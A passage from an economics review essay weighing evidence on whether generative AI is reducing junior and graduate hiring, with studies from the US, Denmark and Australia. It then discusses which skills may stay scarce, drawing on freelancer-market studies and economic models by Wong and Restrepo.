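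### Firms that build AI into their work

Occupations differ in many ways besides AI exposure, so it helps to check whether the firms that adopt AI are the ones cutting junior jobs. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They searched almost 200 million job advertisements for AI terms and used a language model to pick out jobs for people who would install or run generative AI in the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such job. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

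From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at AI adopters followed the same trend as at other firms. It began to fall behind in early 2023 and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to those firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and that trend did not change. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm also shows a relative fall of about 9%, so the cause cannot be a shock that affected both groups equally.

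Slower hiring accounts for the decline. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. The decline was steepest for juniors from middle-ranking universities and smaller for those from the most and least prestigious ones, so a more prestigious degree did not always mean a smaller decline.

After 2023, adopters' junior advertisements also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, but their senior advertisements did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that these firms gave juniors harder tasks, even though in many experiments AI lets beginners do work that once required more experience.

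These results are more direct evidence than a comparison of occupations, but they account for only part of the decline. If adopters employ about 16% of all juniors, a 9% fall there removes only about 1.4% of junior jobs. AI-exposed occupations lose more than that, but still far too little to produce the gap in the payroll records. Either many firms cut junior hiring because of AI without advertising for anyone to install it, or much of the gap has another cause. Adopters are also larger than other firms and chose to adopt, so something else about them may have reduced their need for juniors.

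### Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used a broader definition of adoption. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, law and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of everyone's jobs, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not reduce early-career employment more than other workplaces, even when they also provided their own chatbot and training. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on the earnings or hours of people who used chatbots.

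Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users who weren't encouraged, but the gap was the same before ChatGPT existed. So skill with chatbots, though a form of general human capital, had not measurably raised pay by the end of 2024. Some users did move into new occupations, often better-paid ones, but too few to change average pay.

The Danish and American studies of adopters may disagree because they define adoption differently. An accountant who is encouraged to use a chatbot stays in charge of the task, but a firm that hires someone to build AI into its routines may be able to do without the accountant. Ide and Talamàs make a similar distinction in their model between AI that only advises and AI that works alone. The speed of AI progress does not explain the disagreement between the two studies, because they cover much the same period.

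Neither study can fully measure what happens at firms that have not adopted AI. Comparing adopters with these firms will understate AI's effect if the non-adopters also hire fewer juniors because they expect to use AI soon, but it will overstate the national loss of jobs if they hire the juniors whom adopters turn away. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that another American study found employment growth of 10% in the two years after firms bought AI tools. That figure covers all staff, so the firms could still have hired fewer beginners.

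### Graduates looking for work

If firms had stopped hiring graduates on a large scale, graduate unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this in the Current Population Survey, the same household survey that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used for wages. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

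Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The unemployment rate excludes graduates who want a job but have not recently searched for one. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

This result conflicts less with the payroll records than it seems. For every 100 young workers, the payroll sample lost about six AI-exposed jobs and gained about four others. The gap between exposed and other occupations reflects both the loss and the gain, while unemployment depends mostly on the net loss of about two jobs. A computing graduate who takes a warehouse job is employed, even though their occupation-specific training now earns them nothing. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may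 be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

Fairlie and Wu's baseline could also hide a gradual change. They compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers, so if AI began to reduce hiring in 2023 or 2024, the baseline already includes part of the effect. Their result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline.

The comparison group also matters. According to *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*, Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that many young people without degrees had given up looking for work, so their unemployment rate made their prospects look better than they were. When the two counted everyone up to 25 except full-time students, non-graduates had fared even worse than graduates. EPI's *Class of 2026* also finds rising unemployment in both groups and argues that AI is probably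 not the main cause, since young graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That is a good argument about young people as a whole, but it does not show what happened within exposed occupations. In the payroll records, the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

Losses are clearer in studies that compare graduates by subject or track people moving into jobs. In ten years of university surveys, The Economist found that full-time employment fell by only 1.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 for graduates in the least exposed subjects, such as education and civil engineering, but by markedly more for those in subjects like computer science. Switzer's *The kids aren't alright* reports an Anthropic study in which young people's rate of finding jobs in exposed occupations was 14%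 lower than in 2022, with no such fall for people over 25. The Anthropic researchers note that some young people may instead have stayed in their old jobs, chosen other occupations or returned to study.

### Australia

Young Australians have done better. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the government's employment department (DEWR), found that employment grew slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among older people between November 2022 and February 2026, partly because the young population grew. Unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 was 5.4%, lower than at any time in the five years before the pandemic, and a growing share of these graduates worked in jobs that require a degree. Employment of software developers, who are highly exposed to AI, had risen by 25%.

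Across all ages, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. DEWR's statistical model links a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to employment about 2% below the earlier trend. The result is not statistically significant with two other exposure measures, or when the earlier trend excludes the pandemic. Many of the most exposed jobs are clerical jobs that were already in decline.

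The Australian labour force survey is too small to follow young people in individual occupations, so DEWR could not repeat the payroll comparison. Its figures are evidence against a general crisis for young workers, but they don't rule out a modest shift from exposed to unexposed jobs. DEWR cites another Australian study, based on government records, that finds some signs of lower hiring among younger people in exposed occupations.

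4.2% of Australian workers had joined their employer in the past three months, compared with 5.5% in November 2022. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations doubts that AI is the reason, because interest rates rose over the same period and the fall came from fewer people changing jobs. Moves into work by people without a job remained above their pre-pandemic level.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

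The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Two studies that SIEPR cites find that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those two events. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates and other possible explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The table shows how much less employment grew among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

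| What the compared occupations have in common | Gap in growth, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes no difference, partly because the jobs that depend on them most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. In a separate test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI did not respond differently to unexpected rate changes. Lodefalk (2026) attributes part of the fall in Swedish job advertisements to higher interest rates. Young people's employment in exposed jobs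 in Sweden had fallen about 5.5% by early 2025, much less than in the American payroll records.

Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 this gain had disappeared, and their relative employment then fell by roughly another 17 points. Over-hiring can explain the return to normal but not the later fall, unless firms overcorrected. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference to the results.

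Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that a temporary shock should have faded by 2026, while the gap has kept widening. But in the example of the firm that cut its intake from 25 to 20, that single cut kept reducing the number of young workers for four years. The wider gap therefore shows that hiring has stayed low, but it doesn't show that AI is reducing hiring more each year.

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Deming said that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT and that remote work seemed a more likely cause than AI. The New York Fed found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment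 in 2026.

If remote work rather than AI explains the fall in junior hiring, beginners' knowledge may be worth as much as before, but they learn more slowly away from their colleagues, so firms get less from training them. Bringing people back to the office could then restore junior jobs, but it would not if AI had replaced the work.

In the payroll records, remote work explains only a small part of the gap. The gap also appears in jobs usually done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a much larger role for remote work in online profiles and job advertisements. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from differences in the data, including whether "junior" refers to a person's age or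 to the rank of the job.

Outsourcing is harder to rule out. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because firms can't easily move a receptionist's work abroad. But a firm might adopt AI and send junior programming overseas in the same year. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of juniors with seniors would then include the effect of outsourcing in the estimated effect of AI, because outsourcing affected only the juniors.

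### Why education makes such a difference

The gap in the table halves when comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates, and its margin of error then includes zero. Students who missed classes during the pandemic may have left college less well prepared, which would have given firms a reason unrelated to AI to avoid hiring them. Or AI may replace what people learn at college, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's effect.

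The data can't distinguish well between these interpretations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −9 and −18 as the ends of a range. Poor preparation at college can't fully explain the gap, since it also appears in less educated occupations, but this doesn't show how much of the gap is due to AI.

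### How far the payroll sample represents the country

Large firms and AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of the American economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey than the one Fairlie and Wu used. The figures are again the gap in employment growth among young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, from 2022 to 2024.

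| Industries | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources closely match for industries that employ many programmers, analysts and accountants. They differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the national survey shows employment of young people growing faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of that difference. Young people may also have found similar work outside the industries that were cutting back, which would make the 19% gap a poor estimate of the national loss.

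### Were enough firms using AI?

The decline began before many firms used AI, which is the main reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers had also been shrinking since 2021. But SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, when AI was better and more firms used it.

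By mid-2026 the Census figure was about 20%, and by December it was a quarter, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Part of the increase comes from the Census Bureau having broadened its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and it now asks about any use in the business.

AI use is more common among workers than among firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it every day. The figures for firms are lower partly because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use it, but 92% of employees work at a firm that does.

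Most firms that use AI have not changed their staffing because of it. In the Census survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. But managers may not count vacancies that their firms never advertised, so the survey could miss some of the slowdown in hiring.

Firms could also have cut junior hiring before AI was able to do the work. Training a beginner pays off over several years, so a firm that expected AI to take over junior tasks by 2025 had a reason to hire fewer people in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this directly, but they find it plausible because executives began mentioning AI more often in late 2022. If firms expected too much of AI too soon, they should eventually hire more beginners again. The payroll records showed no such recovery by June 2026.

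## Which skills are becoming scarce, and would any stay scarce if AI could do most work?

Firms that hire fewer beginners may still want some skills more than before. If a skill is becoming scarcer, employers should pay more for it. Job advertisements are only indirect evidence of this, because they show what employers ask for more reliably than what they pay. Most of the skills in this section are general in Becker's sense, meaning they are useful to many employers. "Specific" here means specific to an occupation or field, such as tax law or graphic design.

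### What employers ask for

Mäkelä and Stephany (2025), in *Complement or substitute?*, analysed 11.7 million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2023. Based on earlier research, they expected AI to complement skills such as analytical thinking, technical proficiency, teamwork, ethics and resilience, and to replace basic data handling, summarising, text review, customer service and office administration. They then compared about 48,000 "AI roles", meaning advertisements that named at least one AI skill, with all the others.

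| | Expected complements | Expected substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that an AI role asks for them, compared with other jobs | 22% higher | 35% lower |
| Pay in AI roles that ask for them, compared with AI roles that don't | 4% lower | 8% lower |
| Change in other advertisements asking for them when an industry's AI advertisements rise by 10% | +0.5% | −0.2% (not significant) |
| The same, when a region's AI advertisements rise by 10% | +0.3% | −0.6% |

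Demand for complementary skills moved in the expected direction, but pay did not. The paper's abstract reports a wage premium for these skills, but it appears in only a few cases. Data scientists, for example, are offered 8% more if the advertisement mentions ethics and 4% more if it mentions resilience. Across all AI roles, advertisements that asked for complementary skills offered slightly less than others with similar requirements for education and experience.

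That doesn't show that AI lowered the price of teamwork. The comparison is between different jobs, and employers may mention teamwork more often in lower-paid ones. But by Hamermesh's test, AI complements a skill only if it raises the pay for that skill, and these advertisements don't show that either. They also stop in December 2023, so they mostly describe machine learning from before ChatGPT.

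Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, studied how the requirements of existing jobs changed between 2011 and 2025. O*NET, the American occupational database, rates the importance and required level of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge for each occupation. Cantarella and colleagues matched these to 383 tests of AI systems by comparing their written descriptions. Deductive reasoning ranked as the most exposed to AI and physical strength as one of the least.

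Within an occupation, required levels rose most for the capabilities AI had become good at. If a capability's AI exposure was higher by a quarter of the scale, its required level rose by about 0.5 percentage points more. But total requirements fell in occupations with more exposure overall, by about 3.5 points for the same difference in exposure. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that jobs are becoming more specialised, requiring a narrower range of capabilities at higher levels. The total would also fall if jobs required the same range at lower levels, so the narrowing is less certain than the fall in total requirements.

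The study gives little support to the idea that employers increasingly want judgment. On one of its two measures of AI progress, the link between exposure and requirements was close to zero or negative for judgment and critical thinking, though the other measure showed this less clearly. A bigger problem is that the AI test results date from 2023 to 2025, but most of the period in which job requirements changed came before that, so AI progress can't have caused all of the change. The link also became much weaker when the researchers looked only at required levels and ignored importance.

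### What clients pay freelancers for

Freelance markets should react faster than ordinary employment, because clients hire for short jobs and can compare candidates' prices and records. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. If AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, as it did in many experiments, clients might start choosing freelancers by price instead of skill.

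Siddiq and Zhang used each freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would win, then measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most AI-exposed work relative to unexposed work, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%. In the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

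The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it sounds because a profile's text shows whether someone is a translator, and demand for translation, the most exposed work, fell by about 7% overall. If clients hired fewer translators of every quality, the model would predict fewer contracts for profiles that mention translation. Profiles would then seem to matter less even if clients still chose the best translators as carefully as before. An hourly rate reveals much less about someone's occupation, so its apparent importance would be largely unaffected.

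In a more direct test, Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers whose profiles attracted a lot of work before ChatGPT with those whose profiles attracted little. The stronger group's lead shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10% more in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by about 8% in those four quarters, although the shift over the whole period was too small to distinguish from chance. If clients had come to see a high rate as a sign of quality, demand should have shifted towards more expensive freelancers.

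Part of the shrinking lead may come from how the study measures demand, which is as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If a busy freelancer goes from nine contracts to six and a quieter one from three to two, each has lost a third of their work, but the measured gap between them narrows by 7 log points. Even so, the result agrees with earlier research, which according to *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest and may have been hit hardest.

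Clients may still value credentials that AI can't easily fake. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) studies medals from prediction contests, where organisers score entries against secret answers. Its results don't suggest that such credentials are now worthless. But contestants can use AI, so a medal certifies only what they can do with its help.

Prices can also fall because more people offer the service. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans of 312,143 freelancers on a large marketplace, which many newcomers joined after ChatGPT's launch. Clients also have the same tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes how prices come to depend on the time a job takes with AI. A designer who used to charge $200 for ten hours' work might now get $80 for the same logo, because the client knows it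 takes four hours. The designer would need two and a half times as many clients to earn as much as before.

### General skills or knowledge of a field?

Judgment and teamwork are useful in almost any occupation, while knowledge of tax law is useful in only a few. So far, there is slightly more evidence of rising demand for this kind of specialized knowledge than for general skills. In Cantarella and colleagues' data, the link between AI exposure and rising requirements was about three times as strong for areas of knowledge as for abilities such as reasoning. Skills such as active listening fell in between.

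Freelancers' earnings fit this pattern. Upwork reported in 2025 that people doing AI work earned over 40% more an hour than other freelancers. Kelly Monahan of the Upwork Research Institute said in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) that the growth in earnings came mostly from people who already had experience in their field, such as graphic designers who had started to use image generators. Machine-learning experts were already well paid, so the 40% doesn't measure the return to learning AI. But Monahan's account suggests that people earn the most from skill in using AI when they also know the subject, which is consistent with Anthropic's records of coding sessions.

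General skills do better in Mäkelä and Stephany's results, but only in how often employers ask for them. An employer can want teamwork in every job and still not pay extra for it if most applicants have enough. Knowledge of a field takes years to acquire, so its supply can't grow as quickly when demand rises.

### Are people learning different skills?

Human capital theory predicts that people will move their learning towards skills they expect to raise their earnings. Freelancers can do this quickly, and *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) finds that they use AI to organise their learning and keep up with what clients want. But skills learned from a chatbot are hard to prove to clients, because they come without a certificate or a colleague who can vouch for them. If clients don't pay for a skill they can't see, freelancers have less reason to learn it, even if it's useful.

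*From Producing to Validating* argues that this can become a spiral. As prices fall, freelancers need to finish more jobs, so they hand more of their work to AI and learn less, which makes their own skill worth less. This is plausible, since experiments show that people often learn little when AI does the thinking for them, but the paper doesn't measure it. Siddiq and Zhang expect freelancers to invest less in credentials and reputation if these bring in less work, but we can't tell from their data whether that has happened.

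Students respond slowly to changes in pay because a degree takes years. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman showed that this delay can produce cycles in engineering. When starting salaries were high, more students enrolled. Their graduation several years later pushed salaries down, which discouraged the next group. If students are now avoiding computer science because junior programmers struggle to find work, the same delay could make programmers scarce around 2030, unless AI has taken over the work by then.

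Even a large change in enrolment would take a long time to affect the price of a skill. If enrolment fell by 30% in a profession with two million members and 100,000 new graduates a year, the profession would have 30,000 fewer entrants a year, equal to 1.5% of its members. After five such years, it would be only 7.5% smaller than if enrolment had held steady. Starting pay might react sooner if employers can't easily use experienced people in junior posts.

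Computer-science enrolment could fall because students expect AI to replace programmers, but also because the job market is weak for other reasons or fewer students are coming from abroad. The subjects students choose instead would be more informative. If they expect AI to do most office work, they should move towards subjects like nursing and teaching, and away from accounting as well as programming.

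### If some skills come only from first-hand experience

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) expects the skills used in work such as nursing and teaching to stay scarce. Wong divides skills by where they come from. People and AI can both learn from books, recordings and other records, but only people can learn from living through a situation, as a teacher does when they notice that a pupil has stopped listening. This differs from the division into codified and tacit knowledge, because AI can learn some tacit knowledge from records of how experts behave.

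In Wong's model, what someone produces in a task depends on both kinds of skill:

$$q = \left[(1-\alpha)\, s_D^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \alpha\, s_H^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $s_D$ is skill learned from records, $s_H$ is first-hand skill, and $\alpha$ is how much the task depends on first-hand skill. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one kind of skill can make up for the other. Wong assumes that AI's first-hand skill is exactly zero. The table shows the consequences when $\alpha$ is one half and AI has four times as much skill learned from records as a person does.

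| | Skill from records | First-hand skill | Output if one skill can make up for the other ($\sigma = 2$) | Output if each needs the other ($\sigma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI, as Wong assumes | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AI with a little first-hand skill | 40 | 1 | 13.4 | 2.0 |

A customer asking when a parcel will arrive needs only a correct answer, so AI can make up for its lack of first-hand skill with more information. A doctor telling a patient about a cancer diagnosis needs both medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient. In the model, AI can never do the doctor's task, however cheap it becomes. Wong gives the example of IKEA, whose chatbot took over about 47% of customer inquiries while the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers.

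As AI makes some things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on what only humans can do. Suppose households spend 50 on things AI can make and 50 on care. If the price of the AI-made things halves and households buy only 20% more of them, they spend 30 on them and have 70 left for care. If the number of carers stays the same, the price of care rises by 40%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol used it to explain why live music and teaching get more expensive as factories become more productive.

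In Wong's main simulation, the real price of first-hand skill eventually rises to about 4.5 times its level before AI. The price of skill learned from records first falls 6%, then rises to about 3.3 times its old level because people in the protected jobs still need it. These increases depend heavily on the share of tasks that AI can never do. First-hand skill ends up at 2.6 times its old price if that share is 65%, and at about 15 times if it is 25%.

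The ranking can also reverse. Wong assumes that the tasks AI can't do rely mainly on first-hand skill. If they rely more on knowledge from records, and need only a little first-hand skill to apply it, the price of knowledge rises more than the price of first-hand skill. Then, even if the rest of the model is right, a student would do better to study medicine from books than to practise bedside manner.

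Wong recommends more apprenticeships, projects and mentoring, and fewer lectures. That advice depends on AI having no first-hand skill, and even a little would change the result. In the last row of the table, AI does the doctor's task a fifth as well as a person. In Wong's model, each task goes to whoever produces more per dollar, so AI would take over this one too once it cost less than a fifth as much as the doctor. In reality, five bad conversations with a patient can't replace one good one, so people might keep the task for longer. But their advantage would no longer be permanent, because it would depend on how good AI becomes.

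The evidence for exactly zero is thin. Wong cites the experiment in which Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4 did worse on one task. But that task combined an interview and company data, both of which people can write down, so a better model might have done it well. Wong also shows that nurses and teachers get nearly the same AI exposure scores as office clerks. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that AI can't do what nurses do.

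### If AI could do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes the opposite, that enough computing power can do any work. That includes a therapist's work, because an AI that is always available and knows a patient perfectly could make up for lacking a human touch. Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and asks what then happens to wages.

The economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as live performance, that the economy can grow without. Even in bottleneck work, people still earn a wage:

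$$W(s) = A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

$\mathrm{CEU}(s)$ is the computing power that AI would need to replace someone with skill $s$ in the most demanding work they can do, and $A$ is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of computing power. Human skill still has a price even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited and an hour of a person's work frees some of it for other uses.

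A simple example shows what determines wages. Suppose everything people buy comes in baskets that each take one hour of care and one hour of design to produce. AI can do both kinds of work, and there are as many carers as designers.

| | Computing power for an hour of care | For an hour of design | For a basket | Carer's hourly pay, in baskets | Designer's hourly pay, in baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
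| At first | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI needs half as much for both | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI improves only at design | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When AI becomes more efficient at everything, replacing a designer costs less, but what the designer buys becomes cheaper by the same proportion, so the designer's real pay stays the same. When AI improves only at design, the designer's real pay falls and a carer's rises. Real pay for a skill therefore falls when AI improves at that skill faster than at making what people buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. That estimate isn't enough to tell whether designers' real pay is falling, because their pay depends on how the fall in price is spread across different kinds of work.

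In each row, the carer and the designer together earn one basket, which is what they could have produced without AI. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because otherwise workers could do better by setting up their own economy without it. Individual workers can still lose, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. For example, if all human work is worth 100 units of computing power, workers get half of all income when the economy has 100 units and 1% when it has 9,900, even though their total pay is the same.

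The guarantee fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land or energy. Suppose demand from data centres raises the price of land and electricity until a basket costs twice as much. The carer and the designer can then each buy only half as many baskets. They can't avoid this by forming a separate economy without AI, because it would need land and electricity too. The owners of the land and power stations receive the gains.

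Restrepo and Wong disagree mainly about how much computing power it takes to replace first-hand skill. Restrepo thinks the amount is finite, though perhaps very large, which puts a ceiling on the wage. Wong thinks no amount is enough, so the price of that skill can keep rising as long as the economy needs more of it. Wages can't keep rising this way in the work Restrepo calls supplementary, since people keep those jobs only because their wages are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

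Before the economy reaches this end point, a skill can earn far more than the cost of replacing it if AI can't yet do some essential part of the work. Once AI can draft contracts, a solicitor can move to giving advice. Once AI can also give advice, the solicitor has no other work to move to, and pay drops to the cost of the AI. The drop is sudden if computing power is plentiful and the only obstacle was not knowing how to automate the task. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay adjusts more smoothly. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the data centres now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, which would make a sudden drop more likely.

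### How quickly AI is catching up with experts

The gap between AI and experts can narrow quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The increase took about eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

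Even the best agent therefore fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. It may have lacked judgment, such as knowing when a first attempt isn't good enough, but we can't tell from its success rate. A model also wouldn't need first-hand experience in Wong's sense to acquire such judgment, because it could learn from the records professionals leave whenever they correct a draft or drop a weak idea.

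Work such as research also requires judgment about what to do, whereas a freelancer's client has already decided what the project should be, so progress on freelance projects may not carry over to it. In a test closer to such work, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member tried AI agents on three tasks that people at Epoch AI had already done. Three tasks are too few to show a trend.

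Whether a beginner should acquire that judgment depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires it. Suppose it adds 20 thousand a year to the beginner's pay for as long as AI lacks it. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra pay is worth about 346 thousand today if it lasts for a forty-year career, but only 88 thousand if it ends after five years. If learning the judgment costs 100 thousand in fees and lost pay, it is worthwhile only if AI will lack it for at least another six years.
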